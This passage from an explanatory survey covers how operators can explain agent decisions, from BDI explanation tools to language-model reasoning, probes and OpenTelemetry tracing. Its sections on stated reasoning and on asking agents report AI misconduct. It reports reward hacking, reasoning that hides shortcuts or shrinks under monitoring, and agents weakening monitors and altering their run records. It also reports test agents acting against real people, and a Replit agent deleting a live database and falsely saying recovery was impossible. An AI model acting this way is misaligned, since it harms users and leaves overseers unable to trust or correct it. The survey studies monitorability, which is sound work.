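The fourth step is Ex-Plan's main advance, because it gives the user a moment in the log as well as a condition. How much that moment explains depends on how the programmer wrote the plans. In another of the paper's three scripted scenarios, a car turns left instead of right after a traffic warning. The right-turn plan requires the belief that the chosen route is "right", and the event Ex-Plan finds is the removal of that belief. From this event alone, the user learns little more than that the car had stopped planning to turn right. The traffic warning came earlier, and Ex-Plan can trace the removal back to it only if the log links the removal to an earlier plan.

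The refund example shows a more serious gap. Suppose the operator asks why the checking agent reported "no refund" instead of "refund sent". The third step correctly finds the missing condition, a belief that the copy lists the refund. But no event added or removed that belief, so the search in the fourth step finds nothing.

AgentSpeaX, by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, does better here because it looks at the agent's beliefs at each moment and not only at changes. For the checking agent, it would report that the context of "report paid" failed at second 35. It adapts the earlier method's desires, beliefs and valuings to real AgentSpeak runs by stamping each factor with a time. The times matter when an agent repeats itself. In the case study, a cleaning robot scans a series of locations, and somebody asks why it picked up garbage at time 2. An excerpt of the answer contains eight factors,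 including that there was no garbage at time 1 and that there was garbage at time 2, which would contradict each other without the times.

AgentSpeaX also adds two message types, AskWhy and TellWhy, so that one agent can ask another for its reasons. The asking agent suspends the intention that prompted the question until the reply arrives. Before ordering a second payment, the planning agent could in principle have asked the checking agent why it had reported "no refund". It would have learned that the ledger copy listed no refund, which is at least a hint that the copy might be old. The explanation program works, but for the case study the researchers translated the robot's run into the program's input format by hand.

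### What happens when people read the explanations

Yan and colleagues had not tested their tool with users, and neither Ex-Plan nor AgentSpeaX comes with a user study, so none of this work shows that the explanations help anyone. Most of the evidence on whether such explanations help comes from Winikoff's work on valuings and contrast.

Winikoff and Sidorenko's *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* surveyed people about explanations built from beliefs, desires and valuings. Participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings, and explanations with only one factor seemed to be too short. The second finding counts against tools that answer each question with one earlier event, as Yan and colleagues' prototype usually does.

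The largest set of results comes from *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*. The study recruited adults through Prolific, an online platform, and assigned them at random to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Each participant read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. The analysis included 104 of the 161 responses, about 35 per group.

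Trust ratings were higher for contrastive explanations than for full ones, with medians on a five-point scale of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. People who read contrastive explanations were also more confident that the system had done the right thing in two of the six scenarios, but they reported better understanding in only one. With six tests at the usual significance threshold, chance alone would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time, so the evidence for better understanding is weak. Ratings of explanation quality did not differ.

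When participants saw both kinds side by side, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one addressed why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. This suggests that participants may have preferred the full explanation because they had never thought of tossing the pancake.

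Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who received full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none. The paper suggests that long or complicated explanations may put people off. It also cites a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which people who received explanations were less likely to follow a system's recommendation.

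These numbers call for some caution. The study excluded 27 people, about a fifth of those who had passed the attention checks, because their answers to two sets of questions about trust were inconsistent, and trust was one of the main outcomes. More importantly for operators, the paper describes the systems as trustworthy. More trust is a good result in that setting, but participants never had to find a fault. On the day of the double refund, an explanation that lowered confidence in the checking agent would have been useful. A study by Omeiza and colleagues, which the same paper cites, is closer to an operator's work. Contrastive explanations of a self-driving car did not significantly improve people's understanding, but did help them assign responsibility for a collision or near miss.

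Radeva and Cardoso ran a controlled study of whether people find a BDI agent easier to read while working alongside it in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. According to the abstract in EMAS's *Programme*, for a 2026 workshop on engineering multi-agent systems, participants found the BDI agent more predictable than teammates trained by deep reinforcement learning, and its intentions easier to interpret. This finding supports the BDI architecture more than any method of explanation, since an agent can be easy to follow without answering questions.

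### Are BDI agents explainable by design?

Yan and colleagues repeat the common claim that the BDI architecture in principle supports explainability by design. Dennis and Oren are more sceptical, noting that low-level plans are often too fine-grained to follow easily and that understanding them may take about as much effort as debugging any other program. The explainability claim seems right for questions about which plan the agent chose and which stored conditions allowed it. Four harder cases show how far it holds.

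The first is a wrong belief. Yan and colleagues planted a bug in the beer robot by deleting the line that records a delivery. The robot then ordered five more beers straight after receiving five, an error similar to the double refund. The ordinary console output showed two deliveries and no error. The narrative showed the robot choosing the plan for an empty fridge, which would lead a developer to the missing update. This worked because the fault was inside the robot's program. In the double refund, the checking agent's belief matched what it had read, but the ledger copy was out of date. None of the methods above would reveal this unless the agent also stored the time of the copy's last refresh and used it in a plan.

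That repair would need a third plan, "report unknown", for cases where the copy is older than the latest attempt to pay. Until somebody writes it, the operator's best question is "why did you say 'no refund' and not 'not known yet'?". Ex-Plan would have nothing to compare, because no plan contains the second message. Dennis and Oren's dialogue handles this better, but only if the operator thinks of the missing plan and proposes it. The agent can then reply that the plan isn't in its library, which identifies the problem.

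Long logs are harder for people to handle than for computers. Yan and colleagues' sample log of one refused beer has 12 entries, so at that rate an agent handling 100,000 requests a day would add 1.2 million entries daily. Their prototype keeps the whole history in memory and was not meant for such runs. Ex-Plan's search time grows only in proportion to the log's length, which is manageable, but the user must still pick out the event to ask about. Davies and Esfandiari expect this to be difficult while an agent is running. A long log can also be incomplete. In Yan and colleagues' version of the beer robot, the daily limit is a rule that counts the day's beers, so it takes effect without any logged change to a "too much" belief. Ex-Plan can't trace such a condition unless the platform also logs the results of rules.

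Learned components weaken the claim most. EMAS's *Programme* includes a driving system by Wang, Amado and Cardoso in which a neural network estimates the risk of a collision and passes its assessment to a BDI agent as beliefs. The system improved safety measures in simulation. However, the BDI agent treats the learned estimate like any other percept, and its explanations go no further back than percepts. Its log could show that the agent braked because it believed the risk was high, but not why the network estimated a high risk.

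Learned plans cause a different problem, because Ex-Plan assumes that the plan library stays fixed after the agent starts. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues warn that plans written by a language model may be harder to trace because they lack a stable symbolic structure. A log could still record the text of each generated plan and when the agent adopted it, but not why the model wrote it. In *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (2026), a short summary of their earlier paper, Yan, Burattini and colleagues nevertheless suggest extending their framework to agents built on language models, with goals and beliefs as the shared vocabulary. This would first require obtaining those goals and beliefs from a program that doesn't store them.

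## Finding the goals and beliefs of language-model agents

If the shop builds its planning agent on a language model, an operator has no belief store to check for what the agent wanted and believed when it ordered the second refund. The operator can use several substitutes, and the invented entries below show what each might contain.

| Record | What it might contain for the second refund |
|---|---|
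| Instructions and task | "Settle refund requests promptly and never pay twice"; a request for £80 |
| Plan or to-do list | 1. Pay. 2. Check. 3. Close the request |
| Context (everything the model had read) | The timeout error and the checking agent's message, "no refund" |
| Memory file | "The bank often times out without paying", saved last month |
| Stated reasoning | "The ledger shows no refund, so I will order the payment again" |
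| Answer to a later question | "I ordered it again because the first payment had failed" |
| Internal activations | A reading that puts the probability of "already paid" at 30% |

These entries suggest different beliefs, which need different fixes. An agent that thinks the first payment failed is mistaken, while one that assigns a 30% chance to "already paid" is risking the shop's money.

### Instructions and plans

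An agent's instructions are useful evidence because somebody wrote them before the agent acted, so they can't be an excuse made up later. They show the operator which goal the agent received, but not whether it pursued that goal, or only that goal. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents taking a cybersecurity test went beyond their task and acted against real people. Someone who read only the task description would have badly misunderstood what those agents were doing.

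Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives one reason a model may read a rule without adopting it. If training rewards an agent for finishing a job and penalises it only when an imperfect monitor notices a broken rule, training favours breaking the rule whenever the extra reward exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. With an extra reward of 10, a penalty of 50 and a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is only 5, so breaking the rule gives a higher expected reward. The agent may learn to treat rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what people want. The paper analyses incentives and doesn't measure how often real agents learn this.

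A to-do list looks more like the intentions of a BDI agent. The agent writes the list, rereads it as part of its context and ticks off items, so the list helps an operator predict the next step and notice departures. But unlike a BDI agent, which can act only through the plans in its library, a language-model agent can ignore its list or mark a check as done without making it. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that agents' plans and stated reasons for using tools may be plausible justifications that did not determine the outcome.

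Operators can at least catch false claims about what an agent did. *A False Average* (2026) gives a judge model the agent's written reasoning and the exact commands and outputs from its run. The judge looks for claimed actions or results that don't appear in the commands or outputs, and ignores the quality of the agent's approach. It would catch "I checked with the bank" if the agent made no such call. If the agent wrote "I paid again because the ledger showed no refund", the judge could not check whether that was the real reason, because commands and outputs don't record why an agent acted.

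### Information the agent had and beliefs it acted on

A log of every prompt shows what the model could have taken into account. It is most useful as evidence of what the agent did not know. The bank's record of payments never entered the planning agent's context, so the agent could at most have guessed that the first £80 had gone out. Inferring a belief from what was in the context is much less reliable. If page 40 of a manual in the prompt warned that the ledger copy may be out of date, the agent may still have acted as though it didn't have that information.

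Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied this difference in a small maze where they could work out the right move at every step. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9×9 grid. Each prompt included a map of the whole grid, so the agent always had the information it needed. In three examples, the model chose to walk in a direction blocked by a wall, even though it correctly answered that the wall was there when the researchers asked separately.

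Three chosen examples can't show how often this happens, but the same paper also reports counts. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points to see which move it preferred, and asked it six questions about its current situation. The preferred move changed in 682 cases, but at least one of the six answers switched between correct and incorrect at the same time in only 14 of them. In 161 cases the model switched from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of those all six answers stayed correct. A wrong belief about the facts in those questions can't explain these 66 mistakes.

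Okcu and colleagues also define a "belief-action gap":

R = (expected value of the best action) − (expected value of the action taken)

Both expectations use the agent's own estimated beliefs and preferences, so a gap of zero means that the agent acted in line with them. Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. This suggests that reasoning brings actions closer to beliefs, but the simple counts above are more convincing because the preference estimates are unreliable. The researchers inferred the preferences from the agent's moves, and the resulting model predicted only 29.2% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

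Memory files hold notes that an agent keeps between runs. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that store past events, general knowledge and procedures in a database and retrieve entries when needed. A saved note is the closest thing a language-model agent has to a stored belief, because it persists and can shape many later decisions. If the planning agent saved "the bank often times out without paying", the note could help explain a month of double refunds.

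A note in an agent's memory file can affect only the runs in which the agent retrieved it, so operators need a log of retrievals as well as the file. They also need old versions of the file, because the agent may have rewritten it since the run. A note may also record an earlier mistake. *Verify Before You Commit* warns that agents can save unsupported reasoning to memory and carry it into later work.

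### How Watson reconstructs missing reasoning

Many agents in 2024 ran on models that acted without writing out any reasoning. An operator could tell such an agent to think step by step, but that changes the prompt and may change the decision that needs explaining. Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Watson*, cite a study in which asking models to explain their reasoning lowered accuracy on some tasks by as much as 36%. Their tool, Watson, leaves the working agent alone and questions a copy:

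1. Set up a second agent with the same model and settings.
2. Give the copy the original prompt and the original output, and have it write reasoning that could lead from one to the other. Some models can't fill in text between a fixed beginning and end. In that case the copy reasons aloud from the prompt, and Watson discards every attempt that reaches a different answer.
3. Hide each part of the prompt in turn, run the original agent's model again, and measure how much the probabilities of its output shift. A large shift means that the hidden part mattered.
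4. Have another language model reject any reasoning that neglects the parts that mattered most or dwells on those that mattered least.
5. Summarise what the surviving attempts have in common.

The third step is the most valuable for an operator because it tests causes. If hiding the message "no refund" makes the planning agent wait, the message helped to produce the second payment. The second step is weaker because the copy may have the answer before it starts. It then constructs an explanation that leads to that answer, and several explanations can use the same evidence. Watson's filter would accept both "no refund, so the bank must have failed" and "no refund, so paying again is the quickest way to close this request", because both rely on the checking agent's message.

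Rombaut and colleagues first tried Watson on two failures of AutoCodeRover, an agent that finds and fixes bugs. In one, the reconstructed reasoning focused on a test file. After a developer added a hint that the fix was not in any test file, the agent found the right place. In the other, the reconstructions never mentioned a method named in the bug report, and a hint pointing to that method also worked. However, ruling out the wrong file would help an agent whether or not the reconstruction was accurate.

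A comparison on multiple-choice exam questions controls for this. A language model wrote hints for the agent, based on either the agent's answer alone or the answer plus Watson's reasoning. Over three sets of 374 questions, adding the reasoning changed first-attempt accuracy by −0.6, +1.6 and +2.6 percentage points with the fill-in method, and by −2.4, +2.9 and +1.6 points with the other method. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. They also measure whether the reconstructions are useful, not whether they are faithful.

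Newer models write out their reasoning before they act, and most research has moved from reconstructing reasoning to testing what the models write. The problem Watson addresses remains, because operators don't always receive this text. *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 survey of AI governance methods, found that Anthropic could return a model's raw reasoning, while OpenAI's reasoning models gave only summaries. It also notes that Google's Vertex AI platform displayed the full text in its console but gave calling programs only a cryptographic signature.

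### Whether stated reasoning drives the action

Stated reasoning is the only one of these records in which the agent names a goal, weighs options and picks one while acting. Researchers can test whether this text affects what the agent does by replacing it and seeing whether the action changes.

Okcu and colleagues did this with 396 pairs of decisions from the maze. They gave the model the map from one decision and the opening part of its reasoning from another, where it had made a different move. The model then gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made on that map. The researchers also tried inserting a single sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice every time if its eventual move had a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where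 that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents that move log files, some of which are locked. In one test, the lock changed once before the decision. With its own reasoning, one model moved the file in 4 cases where it was locked and 37 where it was unlocked. With reasoning written for the opposite situation, it moved the file in 39 locked cases and 4 unlocked ones. Editing only the explicit statements about the lock changed the action in just one pair, even though it shifted the researchers' readout of what the model took the lock's state to be. The action depended on the rest of the reasoning, so an operator who finds "the file is unlocked" in the text and takes it for the belief behind the move may have picked out a sentence that had very little effect.

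In the maze, the model's preferred move settled at a median of 49% of the way through its reasoning. Okcu and colleagues could identify an explicit written commitment in 753 decisions, and in all but about one of them, the preference settled before the model stated it. The median lead was 523 tokens (words or parts of words). Much of the second half of the reasoning may therefore describe a choice the model had already made, although an inserted sentence could still overturn that choice.

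An agent can also reason badly and still act exactly as it said it would. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em poker. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was required to state its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to break even, the rule it was applying and its decision. When Wang read the decision from a labelled line, it contradicted the action in only 0.7% of cases. A cruder program that searched free text for phrases such as "should raise" put the figure at 26.4%, mostly because the model mentioned moves it then rejected. Other automated searches of agents' reasoning could overcount contradictions in the same way.

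The errors occurred earlier, between the reasoning and the decision. About a third of Haiku's 653 fully readable errors came from misapplying a rule it had just stated correctly. In one hand, it estimated a 42% chance of winning and needed only 16.7%. Its rule was to raise if its estimate exceeded the required chance by more than five points, but it only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Of 218 such errors, 217 were too cautious. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut them from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

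This looks more like a preference for caution, which the rule doesn't mention, than poor arithmetic. The preference would not have been visible in a single hand. An operator who wants to know what an agent values may learn more by counting which way it errs over hundreds of runs than by reading any single explanation. The result doesn't hold for every model, since DeepSeek-Reasoner, a Chinese reasoning model, misapplied its rule in only 8% of its readable errors.

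### What stated reasoning leaves out

Swapping the text shows that it influences the action, but not that it mentions every other influence. To test for omissions, researchers plant an influence and check whether the reasoning mentions it. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers put hints about the answer into questions. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, so its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Models often mentioned the hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they used it, a result that *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites.

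*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) sets an exact standard for such tests. A planted influence caused an outcome only if the outcome occurs with it and would not have occurred without it. An influence that changes the agent's reasoning but not the outcome doesn't count. This standard suits operators, who want to know what to change. It requires running the agent repeatedly with and without the influence, because a language model may act differently from one run to the next even when nothing has changed.

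*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes three kinds of test that Guan and colleagues designed in 2025. In each, a second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning without seeing the final answer. Depending on the test, the monitor must detect a planted influence, identify the steps that solved the task (such as the theorems used in a proof) or predict some property of the answer. Several of the scores are the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the share of real cases that the monitor catches and the share of innocent ones that it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

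An agent's reasoning can be useful to a monitor even when it is incomplete. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, a coding agent's reasoning showed that it was "reward hacking", or taking shortcuts that earn the reward without properly doing the task. *Mind the GAP* looks for cases where an agent names a risk in its reasoning and then makes a forbidden tool call anyway. In these cases, the operator can rule out ignorance as the explanation, because the agent had the relevant information. The method searches for fixed word patterns, so it misses risks that the agent phrases differently.

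Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google studied this effect as part of its safety work on Gemini 4 Argon, which *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces. To estimate what happens when training acts directly on the reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

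In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct training pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. An operator who counted mentions of shortcuts would have thought the model was improving when it was getting worse. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, unmentioned ones became about four times as common. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

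Leaving the reasoning ungraded may not be enough to keep it honest. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an attempt to reproduce earlier experiments with open models, reports that a model learned to cheat while its reasoning described a genuine attempt at the problem. This happened after a common training penalty was added to discourage the model from drifting away from its original behaviour. One plausible explanation is that honest-sounding reasoning stayed close to the original model's and so incurred little penalty. Baum argues more generally that rewarding results can favour motivated reasoning even when nobody grades the reasoning.

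Newer models also need to write down less of their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked this through pre-release testing at the AI Security Institute. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. These figures come from a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Deciding on a refund is easier than solving a competition problem, so such a model could presumably do it without writing anything informative about the decision.

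Recent models are also better at leaving out specified content when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for ordinary use. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models' skill at following such instructions with how unreadable their reasoning was, and found that the relationship depended on the instruction and the test.

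Developers report the same trend in their own models. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a marked decline in how well GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI also found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching, so announcing the monitoring can leave less reasoning to inspect. The most encouraging evidence comes from OpenAI's monitoring of agents in its internal work. These agents had tried to alter the records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring, but 凤凰网科技 reports that their reasoning remained transparent in these cases.

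### Asking the agent why it did it

An operator can ask a language-model agent why it took an action. Unlike the AskWhy message for BDI agents, which retrieves factors from a log, this question makes the model read whatever remains of the conversation and generate a likely answer. The model has no record of the computation behind the action, so its answer is an interpretation of the transcript, much like one that another model might write.

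An agent's account of its own actions can mix true and false statements, as an incident in July 2025 showed. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a programming platform. By Lemkin's public account, the agent deleted the live database during a freeze, despite instructions to change nothing. It wrote that it had broken the freeze because it panicked, and that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

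The agent's admission that it had deleted the data matched the records. Its claim that a rollback wouldn't work was false, as a single attempt showed, but a user who trusted the agent might have given up on recovering the data. No record could confirm or refute its claim that it had panicked. People who delete things in a hurry often say they panicked, and a model trained on human writing will produce the same statement whether or not anything like panic occurred. It would be better to investigate by rerunning the agent from just before the deletion, changing one part of its context at a time. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which didn't require knowing why the agent had acted.

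Answers about facts are easier to check than answers about motives, and they can help predict an agent's behaviour. Around the point where the maze agent settled on a move, about 83% of its answers about its situation were correct. When Okcu and colleagues added these answers to a behaviour-based forecast of when the agent was about to abandon a best move, the forecast's score rose from 0.273 to 0.334, where 1 is perfect. By analogy, "Has the bank paid?" would be a better question for the planning agent than "Why did you pay again?", and the operator could ask it before the second payment.

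### Reading internal activations

A language model computes large sets of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict some fact from these numbers. Okcu and colleagues trained probes on 80% of the maze's possible situations and tested them on the rest. In predicting whether the agent held the key, a probe was 100% accurate before the model reasoned and 89.5% accurate after. Accuracy was much lower for the agent's exact position, at 34.8% before reasoning and 13.1% after, but the probe placed the agent within one step of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after.

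A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The perfect score for the key is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt stated whether the agent held the key, which an operator could have read in the log. Probes would be far more interesting for facts that the prompt doesn't state, such as how likely the planning agent thinks it is that the bank has already paid.

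Editing a model's activations tests whether they affect its decisions, just as swapping text tests whether the reasoning does. Okcu and colleagues chose a set of activations from which they could predict how decided the model was, and pushed them in a direction associated with a particular move. The model made that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as after a push in a random direction. Replacing the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision worked in at most 20.8% of cases, while inserting one sentence of text worked far more often. They caution that other edits to the activations might succeed, so these results don't prove that the model ignores the information.

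Most operators face more basic obstacles. To train a probe for "already paid", an operator would need many past decisions labelled with what the agent believed, and nobody has those labels for a belief that the agent never states. The operator would also need access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models as a service generally don't provide. *Beyond Training* classes this kind of monitoring as still at the research stage.

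## Tracing requests through the whole system

To explain the double refund, the shop's operator has to combine records from three agents, a bank and a database. Each runs on its own machine with its own clock, so sorting the records by timestamp can put events in the wrong order. Distributed tracing avoids this problem by recording which call led to which.

### From happened-before to Dapper

In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport worked out how much anyone can say about the order of events without trusting the clocks. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* defines a relation called "happened before", written a → b, by three rules:

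1. If a and b occur in the same process and a comes first, then a → b.
2. If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a → b.
3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

In Lamport's sense, two events are concurrent if neither could have affected the other. In the double refund, the bank paid at second 5 and the checking agent read the ledger copy at second 35. The bank's confirmation never arrived and the ledger copy didn't refresh in between, so no chain of messages led from the payment to the reading, and the checking agent had no way of knowing about the payment. The two events were therefore concurrent, even though they were 30 seconds apart.

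If a → b, then a could have affected b, but it may not have. The timeout, the message "no refund" and every earlier step of the planning agent happened before the second payment, and the relation doesn't show which of them affected the payment.

Lamport also described a way to number events consistently with this relation. Each process keeps a counter, raises it at every event and attaches it to every message it sends. A process that receives a message raises its counter above the number in the message. An event that happened before another therefore always has the lower number. But an event with a lower number didn't necessarily happen before the other, because concurrent events can have different numbers too. So you can't tell from the numbers which call led to which.

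*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes Google's tracing system, which stores those links explicitly. Dapper gives each request a trace ID and each span its own ID. Each span also stores the ID of its parent, the span that called it. Google put the recording code into a few libraries that nearly all its programs shared, so most teams got traces without changing their own code. Dapper uses Lamport's second rule to limit clock errors. A server can't receive a request before the client sends it, or reply after the client has the answer, so the client's two timestamps set bounds on the server's.

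Dapper was internal to Google. OpenTelemetry, formed in 2019 from two open-source tracing projects, offers much the same design to everyone.

### How the tree comes together

The identifiers usually travel in a short header attached to each call. The common format, a web standard called Trace Context, has four parts: a version number, the trace ID, the ID of the calling span, and a set of flags, one of which indicates whether the caller is recording the trace. In the refund example, it works as follows:

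1. The planning agent's harness receives the customer's request, invents a random trace ID and opens the root span.
2. When it calls the payment agent, it puts the trace ID and the root span's ID in the header.
3. The payment agent's harness reads the header and opens a new span with the same trace ID, storing the root span's ID as its parent. Before calling the bank, it puts its own current span's ID in the header.
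4. As each span ends, the machine that ran it sends a record to a central store, without waiting for the others.
5. The store groups the records by trace ID and hangs each span under its parent. The span with no parent is the root.

Every program along the way has to pass the header on. DZone's tutorial *Part 3* adds it to calls from an agent through a gateway to an ordinary web service. If the gateway dropped the header, the service would start a new trace, and the operator would see one request as two unrelated ones.

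Here is a possible trace of the double refund, with most of the model calls left out. It includes the bank's own spans, which an outside company would rarely share with the shop.

| ID | Parent | Span | Seconds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Planning agent handles the request | 0–39 | OK |
| B | A | Payment agent runs | 2–33 | Timeout |
| C | B | Tool call: pay £80 | 3–33 | Timeout |
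| D | C | Bank makes the payment | 4–5 | OK |
| E | A | Checking agent runs | 34–35 | OK |
| F | E | Tool call: read the ledger copy | 35 | OK |
| G | A | Planning agent's model chooses the next step | 35–36 | OK |
| H | A | Payment agent runs again | 36–39 | OK |
| I | H | Tool call: pay £80 | 37–39 | OK |
| J | I | Bank makes the payment | 38 | OK |

Spans D and J are two successful payments within one request. The trace also shows where the first fault occurred. Span C timed out even though span D, below it, succeeded, so the payment went through but the confirmation was lost. Without the bank's spans, the same trace would show one failed payment followed by one successful one, which looks like a healthy recovery. The operator would then need the bank's list of payments to see that both payments went through.

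The trace still doesn't show the reason for the second payment, because span G records only that a model ran for one second and succeeded. The tree also doesn't link the step that read the ledger copy (F) to the second payment (H and everything below it). A parent link shows only what called a step, not what prompted the call, and the planning agent called both the checking agent and the payment agent. Anthropic's guide to its software kit for building agents lists what operators need to see: which tools the agents called, how long each model request took, how many tokens it used and where failures occurred. A trace can show all of these, but the list doesn't include why an agent acted as it did.

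### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

OpenTelemetry also publishes naming conventions so that people can search spans from different developers together. Its working group on generative AI started in April 2024 with calls to language models, according to Greptime (2026), and has since moved on to agents, tools, recorded content and quality scores. The table shows the three most important kinds of span, based mainly on OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

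| Step | Span name | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Invoking an agent | `invoke_agent` and the agent's name | The agent's ID and version; the conversation's ID; the model; token counts |
| Calling a model | The operation and the model, such as `chat gpt-4` | The provider; the model requested and the model that answered; token counts; why the model stopped |
| Running a tool | `execute_tool` and the tool's name | The tool's name; the ID of the call |

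Some of these attributes can help explain why an agent's behaviour changed. For example, the spans may show that a new version of the agent went live or that a different model began answering the same requests. None of these attributes records a goal or belief, although developers can add their own.

The conventions also define a span for planning, but Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, notes that these spans do not expose a model's private reasoning. They also appear only if the agent's software emits them. Wang adds that the conventions provide a standard place to record a score, such as a rating of an answer's correctness, but another program has to do the scoring.

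A span for a model call should cover automatic retries as well as the first attempt. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) warns that otherwise a rejected call followed by a successful one can look like a single fast call. This rule suits model calls, which usually do no harm when repeated. But each payment attempt should have its own span, because a payment tool that retried inside a single span could pay a customer twice and record one success.

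Providers can use the same name for different quantities. Under the conventions, the input token count should include tokens that the provider cached from an earlier call. Holloran notes that OpenAI's count includes them and Anthropic's does not. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, 9,000 of them read from the cache, OpenAI would report 10,000 and Anthropic 1,000. An operator who charted both numbers without adjusting them would conclude that one agent had processed a tenth as much input as the other.

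The conventions are still unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and Wang found no official release there by 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran reported that OpenTelemetry still marked everything in it "Development", which means names can change. The name for the number of tokens written to a cache has already changed from `cache_creation` in an earlier copy of the agent conventions to `cache_write` in Holloran's code. A chart that searched for the old name would go blank.

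### Joining the traces of several agents

Teams often build and run their agents separately. The open-source project AGNTCY, which builds infrastructure for multi-agent systems, says in its *Observability SDK* that agents recorded in isolation produce "fragmented trace trees", one for each agent. Its software extends OpenTelemetry to carry identifiers for the session, user and workflow from agent to agent, so a tracing tool can join the fragments. The software covers messages sent through Agent2Agent, a protocol for delegating tasks between agents, and the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools.

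*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system built by IBM researchers that has the problem AGNTCY is trying to solve. Its agents work as a team to answer engineers' questions about IT systems by finding data, writing queries and drawing charts. Five of them record their model and tool calls with software based on OpenTelemetry, but each writes to its own log. To follow one request, an engineer has to join the logs of every agent it reached, because the spans are all recorded but not linked into a single trace. Siddharth and colleagues say that passing the trace context along with the Agent2Agent messages would let engineers follow a request directly.

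AGNTCY also adds measures of the whole team, such as its response time and how accurately agents delegate tasks. Response time can be calculated from timestamps, but measuring delegation accuracy requires somebody to decide which agent should have received each task. Even then, the accuracy figure can mislead if most tasks belong to one agent. Siddharth and colleagues tested how their system routed 351 requests, 289 of which belonged to the same agent, so a router that always chose that agent would have scored 82%.

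On 14 October 2026, Anthropic released a public beta of trace export for the Claude Platform, its service for building agents (*Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform*, 2026). The export sends each agent turn, model call and tool use to the customer's own tracing tool, with timings, token counts and IDs. It follows OpenTelemetry's conventions, so these spans can appear alongside those from the rest of the customer's software. This is especially useful for agents that Anthropic runs on its own servers, where customers can't add recording code to the agent's loop.

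Adoption is uneven even within one company. Honeycomb, which sells a tracing tool, tells customers that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, doesn't set agent names, token usage or the standard span names. Customers can add the missing details before the data is stored. When nobody can change a program, other software can record some of its calls from the operating system. OpenTelemetry (2026) brought instrumentation of this kind to version 1.0 in October.

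### Causes that leave no link

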